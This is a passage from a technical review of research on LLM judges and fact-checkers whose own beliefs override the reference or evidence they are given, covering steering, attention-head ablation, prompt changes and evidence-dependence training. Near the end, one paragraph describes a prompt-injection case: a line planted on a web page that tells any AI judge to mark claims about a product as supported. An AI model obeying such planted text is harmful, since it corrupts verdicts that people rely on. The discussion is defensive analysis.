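|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.6% | 82.2% | 34.8 points | 7.2 points |
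| Qwen3-14B | 86.5% | 96.7% | 21.3 points | 4.3 points |

Steering reduced the bias by about four fifths in both models. Qwen2.5-32B still made almost as many mistakes as before, so the steering mostly spread its errors more evenly between believable and unbelievable conclusions. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose a lot, to 96.7%, but the paper's main table gives the same figure for its accuracy with step-by-step reasoning, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. The researchers chose the layer and strength of the steering by their effect on accuracy and bias, so it may work less well on new arguments.

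Two other studies describe similar remedies for formal reasoning. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) reports that steering reduced the influence of content on syllogistic reasoning and improved accuracy. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) trains small networks to turn the hidden state for a sentence such as "All flowers need water" into the one for "All X need Y". This does inside the model what McKenna and colleagues did by putting placeholders in their sentences.

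### From arguments to documents

These experiments used syllogisms, and none involved checking a claim against a document, so applying their results to that task is an inference. It is reasonable to expect some similarity, because "does this follow from the premises?" resembles "does this document support the claim?", and in both cases the truth of the conclusion should be irrelevant. But a syllogism has only two premises and depends on words such as "all" and "some", while a judge of summaries mostly has to find and interpret the relevant passage.

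Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that models confuse validity with truth because most valid arguments in their training text have true premises. Models could similarly confuse whether a document supports a claim with whether the claim is true, if most claims that passages support in the training text are true, but this is speculation too.

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) report a closer parallel to the confusion between truth and support. They gave ten open models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, but on average the models were 28 points less accurate when X was false. In many of their written explanations, the models checked whether X was true instead of whether the speaker believed it.

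Nguyen and Salim then measured attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the one being processed. When X was false, all ten models attended more to the claim on questions they got wrong than on those they got right, and the difference was significant in nine. To test whether this affected their answers, the researchers reduced the attention from the answer to the claim. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on false claims rose from 59% to 71%. When the question was "Is it true that X?", the same change lowered its accuracy only slightly, from 83% to 80%, so the model hadn't simply become more likely to choose the first option.

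This is causal evidence that a model can answer the wrong question because of how it processes the claim. But the intervention had little, mixed or no effect in the other nine models, so attention to the claim may more often result from the confusion than cause it.

Steering works on models acting as judges, at least for other biases. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how judges are biased by irrelevant cues, such as a note that 87% of reviewers found an answer unhelpful. They compared hidden states with and without each cue in three open judge models. Adding the resulting direction to the hidden state for an ordinary answer reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it when the cue was present brought the score close to normal. Random directions of the same length had less than about a tenth of the effect.

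Xu and colleagues claim that these directions are sufficient to change scores, but not that the bias normally arises through them. None of their cues involved a judge's factual beliefs. An equivalent test for belief would extract a "true" direction from a judge working without a document, then add it while the same judge decides whether a document supports a claim.

### Neurons in a fact-checking judge

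Deng and colleagues looked inside a model that was checking claims against evidence. They compared a prompt that told the model to use only the supplied text with one that supplied no text and told it to use general knowledge.

For each prompt, the researchers ranked the model's neurons (individual units that each produce one number) by activity and kept the most active ones until these accounted for 90% of the total activity. The two sets overlapped by 73.3%. The researchers interpret the overlap as fact-checking behaviour common to both tasks, and the neurons found only with the second prompt as a sign of stored knowledge, which "may compete with the provided evidence".

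The overlap is hard to interpret without a comparison. Many neurons are probably active for almost any English prompt, so the two sets might overlap just as much if one task were translation. The neurons specific to the second prompt may also have responded to its different instruction or much shorter length. Even if they carry stored knowledge, their activity when the model has no document doesn't show that they affect its verdict when it has one.

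### Drift towards the memory-only state

Their second analysis followed the hidden state as they deleted the evidence a judge had cited, round by round. They recorded the final layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Let h⁽⁰⁾ be this state with the full text, h⁽ʳ⁾ the state after r rounds of deletion, and h⁽ᴷ⁾ the state with no document at all. The measure is

D⁽ʳ⁾ = cos(h⁽ʳ⁾ − h⁽⁰⁾, h⁽ᴷ⁾ − h⁽⁰⁾).

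This measure is the cosine between the change in the hidden state caused by deleting evidence and the change that would take it all the way to the model's memory-only state. A value of 1 means that the deletions moved the hidden state straight towards the memory-only state, and 0 means that they moved it at right angles to that direction.

The value rose from round to round on FEVER, SciFact and Check-COVID, with the SciFact average rising from 0.427 to 0.456. A version of the model trained to depend on the evidence drifted less, although the two versions' confidence intervals overlapped on Climate-FEVER. Deng and colleagues conclude that the ordinary model "systematically reverts" to stored knowledge when it loses its evidence.

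On SciFact, the angle falls only slightly, from about 65° to 63°. The starting cosine of 0.43 isn't informative in itself, because both changes are measured from the same point, h⁽⁰⁾. Three unrelated hidden states of equal length would form a nearly equilateral triangle, whose 60° angles have a cosine of 0.5. Hidden states from similar prompts are related, so 0.5 isn't an exact baseline, but memory isn't needed to explain a value of 0.43.

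Shortening the prompt might also contribute to the rise. Each deletion makes the prompt more like one with no document, so the hidden state would probably move towards the no-document state whatever the model was using to reach its verdict. Deleting the same number of irrelevant sentences would show how much of the rise comes from the shortening.

The verdicts also fit poorly with the researchers' explanation. Llama-3.1-8B, the main model they trained, lost nearly all of its correct SciFact verdicts over the four rounds of deletion. If drifting towards the memory-only state meant judging from memory, more of those verdicts should have stayed correct. The drift may partly reflect an internal signal that the model has no evidence.

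Both analyses are correlational because the researchers measured the model's activity without changing it. Neurons and hidden states can differ between two conditions without causing the difference in verdicts. A causal test would be to silence the neurons specific to the memory-only prompt, or steer the hidden state away from h⁽ᴷ⁾, and check whether the judge then gives up more of its unsupported verdicts.

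### Memory heads and context heads

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) made this kind of intervention in question answering. Attention in each layer consists of several units working in parallel, called heads. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 1,200 heads in total. The researchers gave models a false statement followed by a question, such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" They used only questions that the model could answer correctly from memory.

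Some attention heads in the middle and later layers promoted the remembered answer (Paris), while others promoted the one in the prompt (Rome). The researchers called these memory heads and context heads, respectively. Setting the output of context heads to zero raised the average share of remembered answers on the capitals test from 49.7% to 93.7% across eight models. Setting the output of memory heads to zero instead raised the average share of answers taken from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%.

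These are large effects. Heads chosen using questions about capital cities also worked to some extent on questions about languages and continents, and the method improved the models' answers to general questions from retrieved passages. But Jin and colleagues warn that the heads may have other functions, so silencing them could damage other abilities.

A year later, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) showed in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that heads don't have such fixed roles. They identified the four heads in Google's small Gemma-2B whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer when the false statement was a single sentence. When a coherent paragraph backed up the false statement, removing two of the four lowered that probability. For one of them, removal changed the probability by +0.13 with the single sentence and by −0.17 with the paragraph.

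Combining interventions could also make them less effective. With a coherent false paragraph, the probability of the answer the researchers wanted was 0.03 before any intervention. Changing the most useful head raised it to 0.12 and changing the top three raised it to 0.24, but changing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Their explanation is that changing an earlier head alters the input to later ones, which may then behave differently.

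Li and colleagues run the model twice, recording the outputs of selected attention heads during the first run and adding scaled copies of them during the second. On five question-answering and sentence-completion tests where the model should follow the prompt, this raised Gemma's average accuracy from 45.0% to 66.2% and Llama-3-8B's from 43.4% to 66.8%. Neither they nor Jin and colleagues intervened on a model that was judging a claim or grading an answer.

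A judge's prompt is also very different from a one-line question about a capital city, and the balance between memory and context depends heavily on the prompt. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models on conflicts between the two in *Memory vs. Context?*. In most model families, the remembered answer and the prompt's answer became clearly distinguishable only in the second half of the layers, which fits the earlier findings about where the conflict is resolved. But rewording the question could shift the share of remembered answers by up to 95 percentage points in the same model.

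When Fouilhé and colleagues put about 128 tokens of irrelevant text on plant biology between the false statement and the question, the share of answers that Pythia-2.8B took from the prompt rose from 29% to 93%. In some other models, the same kind of text lowered that share by as much as 39 percentage points. Attention heads that control the answer to a short question may therefore have little effect, or a different one, when a model judges a long document.

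## Changing the prompt or the input

Steering a model or disabling its attention heads requires its weights, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't release. Users can still change the instructions, ask for written reasoning, or alter the text the judge reads. These changes are easy to try, but several reduce the bias in some tests and increase it in others.

### Four changes to a grading prompt

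Lee and colleagues tested four changes to GPT-4o's grading prompt in their experiments with swapped references:

- **Firmer instruction:** The prompt warned that the reference might differ from the model's own knowledge, and told it to grade only by the reference and the question.
- **Examples:** The prompt included graded answers to a question about the best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup. The reference was Gianluigi Buffon (the original answer), Jens Lehmann (a plausible mistake) or "Joyce John II" (an absurd one), and a matching answer counted as correct each time.
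- **Reasoning:** The model had to explain its grade in up to five bullet points before giving it.
- **Reasoning with a vote:** The model reasoned several times, and the most common grade won.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy GPT-4o lost under each prompt when the researchers swapped the reference.

| Question set and swap | Standard | Firmer instruction | Examples | Reasoning | Reasoning with a vote |
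|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open, random | 37.3 | 22.5 | 33.3 | 40.3 | 42.7 |
| NQ-Open, plausible | 13.0 | 11.2 | 15.6 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| SciQ, random | 48.7 | 34.1 | 49.2 | 66.2 | 65.4 |
| SciQ, plausible | 22.0 | 20.2 | 26.6 | 17.8 | 11.8 |
| PopQA, random | 27.1 | 18.5 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 16.7 |
| PopQA, plausible | 10.9 | 10.4 | 12.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| FreshQA, random | 32.8 | 21.5 | 28.4 | 35.0 | 39.6 |
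| FreshQA, plausible | 8.4 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

Only the firmer instruction reduced the gap in every row. It removed 30–40% of the gap for random swaps, but only about 5–14% for plausible ones, which are closer to the conflicts a judge is likely to meet. The instruction may work mainly by making clear that a strange reference is deliberate. That would matter most for absurd references, which a judge could otherwise mistake for data errors.

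The examples barely helped with random swaps and slightly widened the gap for plausible ones. All the examples came from a single question, so a more varied set might work better.

The choice of template can matter more than any of these additions. With a different grading template from earlier research, GPT-4o's gap on SciQ was 74.3 points for random swaps and 44.0 for plausible ones. Anyone who writes their own grading prompt should test it with a few swapped references, since a harmless-looking rewrite could easily widen the gap by more than the firmer instruction narrows it.

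### Why reasoning can help or harm

Written reasoning reduced the gap for plausible swaps on all four question sets. On PopQA, the gap fell from 10.9 to 2.3 points. But for random swaps on SciQ, it increased the gap from 48.7 to 66.2 points.

Reasoning made GPT-4o grade more by its own beliefs. If it had accepted only answers that both matched the reference and were true, the gap would have been 50, not 66.2. Its accuracy with swapped references was at most 33.8%, so even if it rejected every answer that matched a false reference, it must have accepted at least 32% of the true answers that contradicted one. With the standard prompt, it accepted only 14.5% of those.

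To find out why, Lee and colleagues read 50 explanations from random swaps where GPT-4o had graded correctly without reasoning and incorrectly with it. In all 50, the model used its own knowledge to override the reference, as it did when it rejected Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy. This is good evidence of how reasoning does harm, but it can't show how reasoning helps, because the researchers read only cases where it had made the verdict worse.

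One explanation for both effects is that reasoning gives the judge a chance to compare the answer with the reference and also to recall the right answer. The comparison probably has more influence when the judge has only a weak belief, but a judge that is sure of the right answer may write it down and grade against that instead of the reference.

The PopQA results fit this better than they fit the researchers' summary that reasoning helps with plausible swaps and hurts with random ones. On PopQA, reasoning also helped with random swaps, narrowing the gap from 27.1 points to 15.7. Many PopQA questions are about obscure subjects, so GPT-4o probably had fewer firm beliefs to recall.

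### Models trained to reason

Models trained to reason do much better than GPT-4o given a reasoning prompt. With random swaps on NQ-Open, the ordinary version of Qwen-3-30B was 69.7% accurate and the reasoning version 91.5%. With plausible swaps on SciQ, the figures were 72.6% and 95.7%.

With random swaps, the reasoning version of the smaller Qwen-3-4B was also 9 to 11 points more accurate than the ordinary version on three of the four sets. On SciQ, the two versions made different kinds of error. The ordinary version accepted only 18.3% of the answers that matched a false reference, but it correctly rejected 91.2% of the true answers that contradicted one. The reasoning version, as described earlier, usually accepted both. Someone who switched to it because the ordinary version was too harsh could get a judge that accepts answers contradicting the reference when they match the model's own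 knowledge.

Alibaba released the ordinary and reasoning versions as separate models, so they may differ in ways other than reasoning. A cleaner test would give one model both kinds of prompt before and after reasoning training. Still, a large model trained to reason is a better choice than a reasoning prompt.

### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

In 2023, McKenna and colleagues added a similar instruction to their inference test. They described the sentences as hypothetical and told GPT-3.5 to "ignore the veracity of these statements". With random premises, the model still wrongly accepted hypotheses it judged true more often than it wrongly accepted the others. The instruction only reduced the gap from 22.5 to 21.4 percentage points.

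With the instruction, the difference on the original sentence pairs grew from 14.0 to 16.5 points. GPT-3.5 answered "entails" slightly less often, whether or not it judged the hypothesis true. Replacing the original names with common ones still lowered its recall by 32.7 points, compared with 37.0 without the instruction.

GPT-3.5 is very old, and newer models follow instructions better, but stronger wording can still lower scores. Sun and colleagues tested three versions of their question-answering instructions, ranging from "Try to answer based on" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". Mistral-7B's average score across tasks rose slightly, from 45.7 with the weakest wording to 49.5 with the strongest, while OLMo2-7B's fell from 45.2 to 30.8. Both models are small, but people tend to choose small models when they need a cheap judge.

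In September 2026, Kochelka and colleagues gave an even more explicit prompt to the models that wrote sentences from a list of facts, but not to the judges. They told these models that some of the facts deliberately contradicted common knowledge, that every fact was authoritative, and that the models should not correct, hedge or refuse.

The average faithfulness score fell by only 0.012 on the 1–5 scale, and nearly half of the sentences were identical under both prompts. Llama 4 Scout's score fell by 0.188 and the small Gemma 4 E2B's rose by 0.121, but the largest changes came from formatting in Upper Sorbian, such as vertical bars from the input left in the sentence.

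This is weak evidence against such prompts. The ordinary prompt already told the models to use only the listed facts, and false facts lowered their scores by 0.049 points on average, so there was little bias left to correct. A judge with a large bias might benefit more.

The same researchers also changed the prompt to tell the judge whether the facts were true, counterfactual or fictional. As described earlier, this made DeepSeek more lenient but no more accurate. They also ran the original prompt again to measure random variation.

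| Judge | Scores that changed on a plain rerun | Scores that changed after disclosure | Agreement with people: original | Rerun | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.1% | 23.5% | 0.592 | 0.568 | 0.499 |
| Kimi K3 | 8.9% | 11.1% | 0.717 | 0.696 | 0.709 |

Agreement is measured by weighted kappa. DeepSeek's scores changed about twice as often after disclosure as on a plain rerun. For Kimi, the effect was too small to distinguish from random variation. Without the rerun, one could have mistaken Kimi's 11.1% for an effect of the new prompt, so a rerun is worth including in any test of this kind.

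### Repeating the passage

Another option is to repeat the passage without changing the instructions. Sun and colleagues found this remedy while running a control. Adding explanations to a passage made models rely on it more, but also made it longer, so the researchers repeated the plain passage until it was about as long as the explained one.

Repetition worked about as well as the explanations, and sometimes better, when models had to follow a passage that contradicted their beliefs. It also distracted them less when they had to ignore the passage. Repetition suits a judge better because it adds no new content, whereas explanations would change the evidence by arguing for the passage's answer.

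Repeating a passage doesn't make it more reliable, though. The researchers link the effect to majority bias, a tendency to prefer whichever answer appears most often in the prompt. In tasks where the model should have reported two conflicting answers, repetition reduced the total number of errors, but the remaining errors disproportionately favoured the answer that appeared more often.

This extra weight helps when the passage is right and the model's belief is wrong, but if the passage is wrong, it makes the error more persuasive and can override a correct belief. The paper's introduction says that repetition lowers performance on tasks that depend on the model's own knowledge, although its detailed discussion describes the harm as fairly limited.

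Relying more on the passage therefore helps a judge that checks whether the passage supports a claim, but not one that checks whether the claim is true. Repetition could be particularly harmful in a fact-checking system that searches the web, because the judge's input may include many pages that copied the same false statement.

These tests used question answering, so they don't show how far repeating the source text would reduce a judge's false rejections. Repetition would also at least double the length of the source text, which takes a lot of compute if the judge reads long reports.

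### Rewriting the premise

An older method changes the input so that the model's beliefs support the right answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* for the same Levy/Holt sentence pairs that McKenna and colleagues had used.

One of their examples is "If lions are fed on hay, then lions eat hay." The inference is valid, but a model may reject it because lions don't eat hay. The method avoids this in three steps:

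1. The model identifies what type of thing each name refers to, such as an animal and a food. This keeps the meaning of the verb stable. A medicine that kills a disease cures it, but a person who kills an animal doesn't.
2. The model writes several versions of the premise that it considers true, using other names of the same types. For the lion example, it might write "Horses are fed on hay" and "Pandas are fed on bamboo".
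3. The model judges whether each new premise entails the matching hypothesis, such as "Horses eat hay". The final score is the average, S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)/n, where sᵢ is the model's score for "entails" on version i.

If a premise is true and the inference is valid, the conclusion is also true. A model that accepts whatever conclusions it believes will therefore tend to give the right answer. The new premises don't have to be true, as long as the model believes them.

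The reverse doesn't always hold, because a conclusion can be true without following from the premise. "Paris is the capital of France" doesn't entail "Paris is the largest city in France", but many other capitals are also their countries' largest cities. With several versions, the model is more likely to find a counterexample, such as Canberra, which isn't Australia's largest city.

The table uses the scale from McKenna and colleagues' experiments, where guessing scores 0 and a perfect classifier scores 100. The models had no worked examples for their verdicts, which probably explains some of the very low scores.

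| Model | Method | All pairs | Belief agrees with the right answer | Belief disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Original question | 23.9 | 82.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Rewritten premises | 35.5 | 56.1 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | Original question | 36.7 | 81.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | Rewritten premises | 50.9 | 69.6 | 23.8 |

Both models improved overall, and the gap between the last two columns shrank from over 80 points to about 46. But much of this reduction came from lower scores on the pairs where belief had helped. GPT-3.5 lost 26 points on those pairs and gained only 10 on the others.

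The method usually needed about ten versions of each pair, so it took about ten verdicts instead of one. One version alone raised GPT-3.5's overall score to 31.2 and Llama's to 41.9. Liu and colleagues also found that rewriting strengthened the word-frequency bias, which they attribute to the models choosing popular names.

A modern factuality judge probably could not use this method. The method tests a general rule about two verbs, such as whether being fed something implies eating it. A judge of summaries usually has to check a particular name, date or figure against a long document, and replacing those details would remove what it is supposed to check.

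### What full deference costs

If one of these remedies worked perfectly, the judge would always follow its input, including any corrupt references. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 followed nearly all the randomly swapped SciQ references, which was the right behavior there. If the same references had entered an answer key by accident, GPT-5 would have penalized correct answers and rewarded ones that repeated the mistakes.

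Whether deference is worth this risk depends on which is right more often when the judge and the reference disagree. Suppose they disagree on 50 questions, and the reference is right on 40 and the judge on the other 10. A judge that always follows the reference gets 10 of these verdicts wrong, while one that always overrides it gets 40 wrong. I would expect a split like this when experts have checked the references. Unchecked references written by another model could be much less reliable, given how many faults Krumdick and colleagues found in those written by GPT-4.

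Asking the judge to report its grade separately from any objection to the reference would reduce this drawback, but none of the four changes to GPT-4o's prompt asked for this. Asking for the grade first would probably be safer, because reasoning sometimes made GPT-4o defer less to the reference.

Sun and colleagues warn that full deference could also make prompt injection easier, although they don't measure by how much. For example, someone could add a line to a web page telling any AI judge to mark every claim about their product as supported.

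The risk probably depends on the remedy. A prompt can tell a judge to accept the facts in a document but ignore any commands in it, although the judge may not always separate the two. Repeating the document is riskier because it also repeats the planted command, and the researchers cite security work in which repetition alone strengthened a model's preference for a particular response. A judge may also need some of its own knowledge to detect a suspicious page, so telling it to disregard all of that knowledge could make detection less likely.

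## Training judges to depend on the evidence

Training can reward a judge for relying on the text, whereas a prompt can only tell it to. Deng and colleagues designed a training method called Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning (REAL) to address the failure in their deletion tests, where judges kept a verdict after the sentences they had cited for it were deleted.

### Each claim with and without its evidence

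REAL uses every training claim twice. In one copy, the model receives the full text and must give the right verdict and cite the evidence. In the other, it receives the text with the evidence deleted and must answer NOT ENOUGH INFO and cite nothing. For example, the claim that Queen formed in London appears once with the sentence that establishes it, labelled SUPPORT, and once without that sentence, labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO.

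Training minimizes the loss

L = −log P(l\*, E\* | c, S) − log P(NEI, ∅ | c, S without E\*),

where c is the claim, S is the set of sentences, l\* is the right verdict, E\* is the evidence, NEI is NOT ENOUGH INFO and ∅ means no citations. P is the probability that the model gives to an answer, so the loss is low only if the model is confident in the right answer to both copies.

The second term causes trouble if the deletion misses some of the evidence, which can easily happen because FEVER's annotators didn't mark every relevant sentence. If another sentence also says that Queen formed in London, the training penalizes the model for reading it correctly. Deng and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-32B look for evidence independently, and added any sentence that at least two of them chose to the evidence already marked. They acknowledge that this can still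 miss some evidence.

### Accuracy and dependence come apart

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B only on FEVER claims, then tested it on new FEVER claims and on the three other datasets from their deletion tests. They also fine-tuned a copy in the ordinary way, using only claims with the evidence in place. Each cell gives accuracy with the full text, followed by immediate sensitivity (how much of that accuracy disappears after the first deletion).

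| Dataset | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 83.08 / 43.79 | 96.18 / 10.75 | 95.66 / 99.06 |
| SciFact | 82.66 / 47.72 | 90.04 / 9.77 | 89.39 / 92.19 |
| Climate-FEVER | 69.35 / 37.14 | 84.45 / 3.92 | 74.86 / 95.58 |
| Check-COVID | 83.05 / 44.72 | 87.91 / 9.24 | 88.90 / 92.64 |

On FEVER, the two trained models are almost equally accurate. When their cited sentences are removed, the ordinary model still gives the original label for about 86% of claims, compared with about 1% for the REAL model. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model more accurate but much less dependent on its evidence.

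The loss helps to explain this. Suppose, leaving citations aside, that a model looks only at the claim and gives the right verdict a probability of p. Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes −log p, which can fall to zero if the model remembers the fact or has learned which wordings tend to go with false claims. Under REAL, the same model can give NOT ENOUGH INFO a probability of at most 1 − p, so its loss is at least −log p − log(1 − p). That is never lower than 2 log 2, or about 1.39, however good its memory is, so the model has to use the text to do better.

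The ordinary model's low sensitivity may also have a simpler cause. The researchers excluded claims that FEVER labels NOT ENOUGH INFO, so the ordinary model apparently never saw that answer in training and may have stopped giving it. Its verdicts would then persist whatever they were based on. However, choosing at random between SUPPORT and REFUTE would be right only about half the time, so a model that scores 86% is probably using memory, uncited evidence or clues in the wording. A fairer comparison would include FEVER's own NOT ENOUGH INFO claims in the ordinary model's training.

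### What the training costs

Sensitivity was also higher on datasets the model wasn't trained on, and with another model. With Qwen2.5-7B, REAL raised accuracy on FEVER from 81.94 to 95.23 and immediate sensitivity from 59.95 to 99.04. On the other three datasets, its sensitivity was between 87 and 95.

Deng and colleagues say that REAL doesn't reduce fact-checking performance, which is true in comparison with the untrained model. On Climate-FEVER, however, REAL is nearly 10 points less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning. The deletions seem to be responsible, because a version trained with the extra evidence labels but no deletions scored 84.79 on Climate-FEVER and beat REAL on the other datasets by 0.4 to 2.2 points.

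Some of the lost accuracy may be due to caution. Every claim in these tests is labelled SUPPORT or REFUTE, so a model loses a point whenever it abstains on the full text. Climate-FEVER consists of isolated sentences from different articles, and a model trained to abstain when evidence is missing may also abstain when it is thin. After evidence is deleted, abstaining always counts as a success. But the REAL model cited only about 63% of the marked evidence on Climate-FEVER, so the shortened texts probably still supported some of the claims on which it abstained.

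The extra evidence labels probably help mainly by teaching the model to cite more of the evidence. On SciFact, leaving them out lowered the share of claims with both a right verdict and a correct citation from 84.86% to 67.40%. The paper attributes this drop to evidence left behind in the shortened texts. But ordinary fine-tuning uses no shortened texts, and the labels improved it almost as much, from 68.56% to 86.16%. Sensitivity was about the same with or without the labels, so leftover evidence doesn't seem to have harmed REAL much.

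### Missing evidence and contrary evidence

The test is nearly the same task as the training, which makes a sensitivity of 99.06 less surprising. In both, someone deletes the evidence and the model should abstain. The other three datasets use new texts and subjects, so their results are more convincing, but the task is still the same.

A judge could also pass it by checking whether any sentence addresses the claim, abstaining if none does, and otherwise answering from memory. This would work well on FEVER, because a model's memory usually agrees with Wikipedia. Even the refuted claims don't do much to expose such a judge, since its memory often contradicts them.

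Suppose someone edits the sentence about Queen to say that the band formed in Leeds. A judge that depends on the text should answer REFUTE to the claim that Queen formed in London. A judge using the shortcut would find a sentence about where Queen formed, remember London, and answer SUPPORT. Deng and colleagues didn't test their model on documents like this. They call their training "counterfactual", but it uses texts with sentences removed, not texts with false statements.

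REAL may well help with belief conflicts too, since most of the difficulty in reading evidence is finding the right sentence. Running the trained model on ConflictBank's altered articles would be an easy way to test this.

Training a judge to depend more on its evidence is less desirable for fact-checking from web searches, where the evidence may be false. In tests by Sun, Shang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B gave the right verdict from memory on 61% of claims. After reading evidence altered to mislead it, it kept the right verdict on only 19% of all claims. For DeepSeek-V3, the share fell from 64% to 45%. REAL trains a close relative of Llama-3-8B, and making that model depend even more on its evidence could make it easier to mislead.

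### Small models that only check support

Other researchers train small models only to decide whether a document supports a claim. These models take little compute to run, and their small size and narrow training might leave them with less knowledge that could bias their judgements.

*MiniCheck* (2024) used much the same idea as REAL two years earlier. In one of its two methods, GPT-3.5 splits a claim into separate facts, and GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact that imply it only when combined. GPT-4 then turns all the sentences into a document that supports the claim. When it rewrites the document without one of the sentences, the new version usually doesn't support the claim. The other method starts from real documents and deletes their sentences one at a time. The best resulting model had 770 million weights and a balanced accuracy of 74.7% on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of documents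 and claims with human labels, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking about 13,000 claims cost 24 cents with the small model and $107 with GPT-4.

For FactCG, Lei and colleagues generated claims that combine several facts, as sentences in real summaries often do. GPT-4o maps a document as a network of linked people, places and things. The researchers pick a chain of three or four links, and GPT-4o writes a claim that covers the whole chain. To make an unsupported example, GPT-4o removes one link from the document. The label follows from how the example was made, so no model has to judge whether the claim is supported, and a model's beliefs are less likely to affect the label.

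*HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B to judge claims against 86,000 web pages. Llama 3.3 70B rewrote each page in a random style and wrote one claim about it. Half of the claims are supported, a quarter contradict the page, and a quarter add information that isn't on the page. Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B then each wrote a verdict with reasons, and the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to prefer the larger model's answer. They dropped examples where Qwen3-32B's verdict differed from the intended label. This removes faulty labels, but it would also remove any case in which Qwen3-32B's own knowledge overrode the page, which is the kind of case a judge most needs in its training data.

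The table gives balanced accuracy on the current, slightly larger version of LLM-AggreFact, as Bergeron and colleagues report it.

| Model | Type | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | General | 32 billion | 77.6 |
| MiniCheck-7B | Support checker | 7 billion | 77.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | Not published | 77.2 |
| GPT-4o | General | Not published | 75.9 |
| HalluGuard | Support checker | 4 billion | 75.7 |
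| Qwen3-4B | General | 4 billion | 73.8 |

FactCG's best version also scored 77.2. Its 1.3-point lead over GPT-4o may not mean much, because Lei and colleagues used separate validation data to choose FactCG's best pass mark for each dataset, and GPT-4o's results had no such tuning. Overall, the checkers roughly match much larger general models. The general models in the table are all old now, and a current one might do better.

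### Do the small checkers depend on the evidence?

Lei and colleagues also ran a deletion test, using supported claims that need at least two sentences of evidence. They removed enough sentences that no complete set of evidence remained, so a careful checker should change its verdict to unsupported. The three MiniCheck models did so for only 34–38% of the claims they had each correctly accepted, and the three FactCG models for 45–54%.

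The highest figure, 54%, is less impressive than it seems, because that model had accepted only about 45% of the supported claims in the first place, compared with about 71% for the MiniCheck model built on the same base. The two models got the same percentage of pairs entirely right. FactCG's other two versions did get more pairs entirely right than their MiniCheck counterparts.

These figures are worse than REAL's, but the test is harder because part of the evidence stays in the text. They also show that a judge can overlook missing evidence even when it knows little about the subject. Models with well under a billion weights probably remember few of the facts involved, so they may have accepted the claims because the remaining sentences used similar words. Ramprasad and Wallace found other signs that MiniCheck relies on surface features of the text. Adding random sentences from the source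 to a faulty summary raised the summary's score without fixing the error, and rewording a sentence with a negation often lowered the score even when the meaning stayed the same.

There is very little evidence on how such checkers handle belief conflicts. Ramprasad and Wallace used their altered articles only with GPT-4o-mini, and neither Lei and colleagues nor Bergeron and colleagues report a test of this kind. In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) deliberately left such conflicts out of their training data. They attached a small detector to the middle layer of a language model to estimate whether each token the model writes is unsupported. They trained the model and the detector together on questions about events more recent than the training data of the models that wrote the answers, so those models should have had no beliefs about the events. This makes unsupported statements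 easier to identify, but it also means the detector is trained on few texts that contradict what a model has learned.

### Training on conflicting references

The most direct remedy would be to train a judge on cases where the right verdict contradicts its belief. Lee and colleagues suggest this as future work for grading answers, but nobody seems to have published a judge trained this way yet.

*JudgeLM* (2023) comes fairly close to training judges to depend on the evidence. It trained them on similar examples with and without a reference answer, so that they would use the reference when they had one and their own knowledge otherwise. This teaches a judge to detect whether it has a reference. But if the references are ordinary correct answers, the judge gets little practice at following one that conflicts with its own knowledge.

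Training data for this costs little to produce. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) used GPT-4o to invent false answers to questions and write a background text supporting each one, then used a fresh chat to check that the text and the answer matched. This produced 29,000 examples for about $78, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. The examples were for training general models, but turning them into grading tasks would only take a matching and a non-matching candidate answer for each question.

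Teaching a judge when *not* to follow the text may be harder. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) trained models on questions that began with a false assumption. The models learned to use the assumption, but they did badly when it was irrelevant and they should have answered from memory. A judge trained only on conflicts where the right answer follows the reference might also accept a false document when a user asks whether a claim is true. The training set would need to include the same documents with both questions, "does this support the claim?" and "is the claim true?", and different right answers for each.
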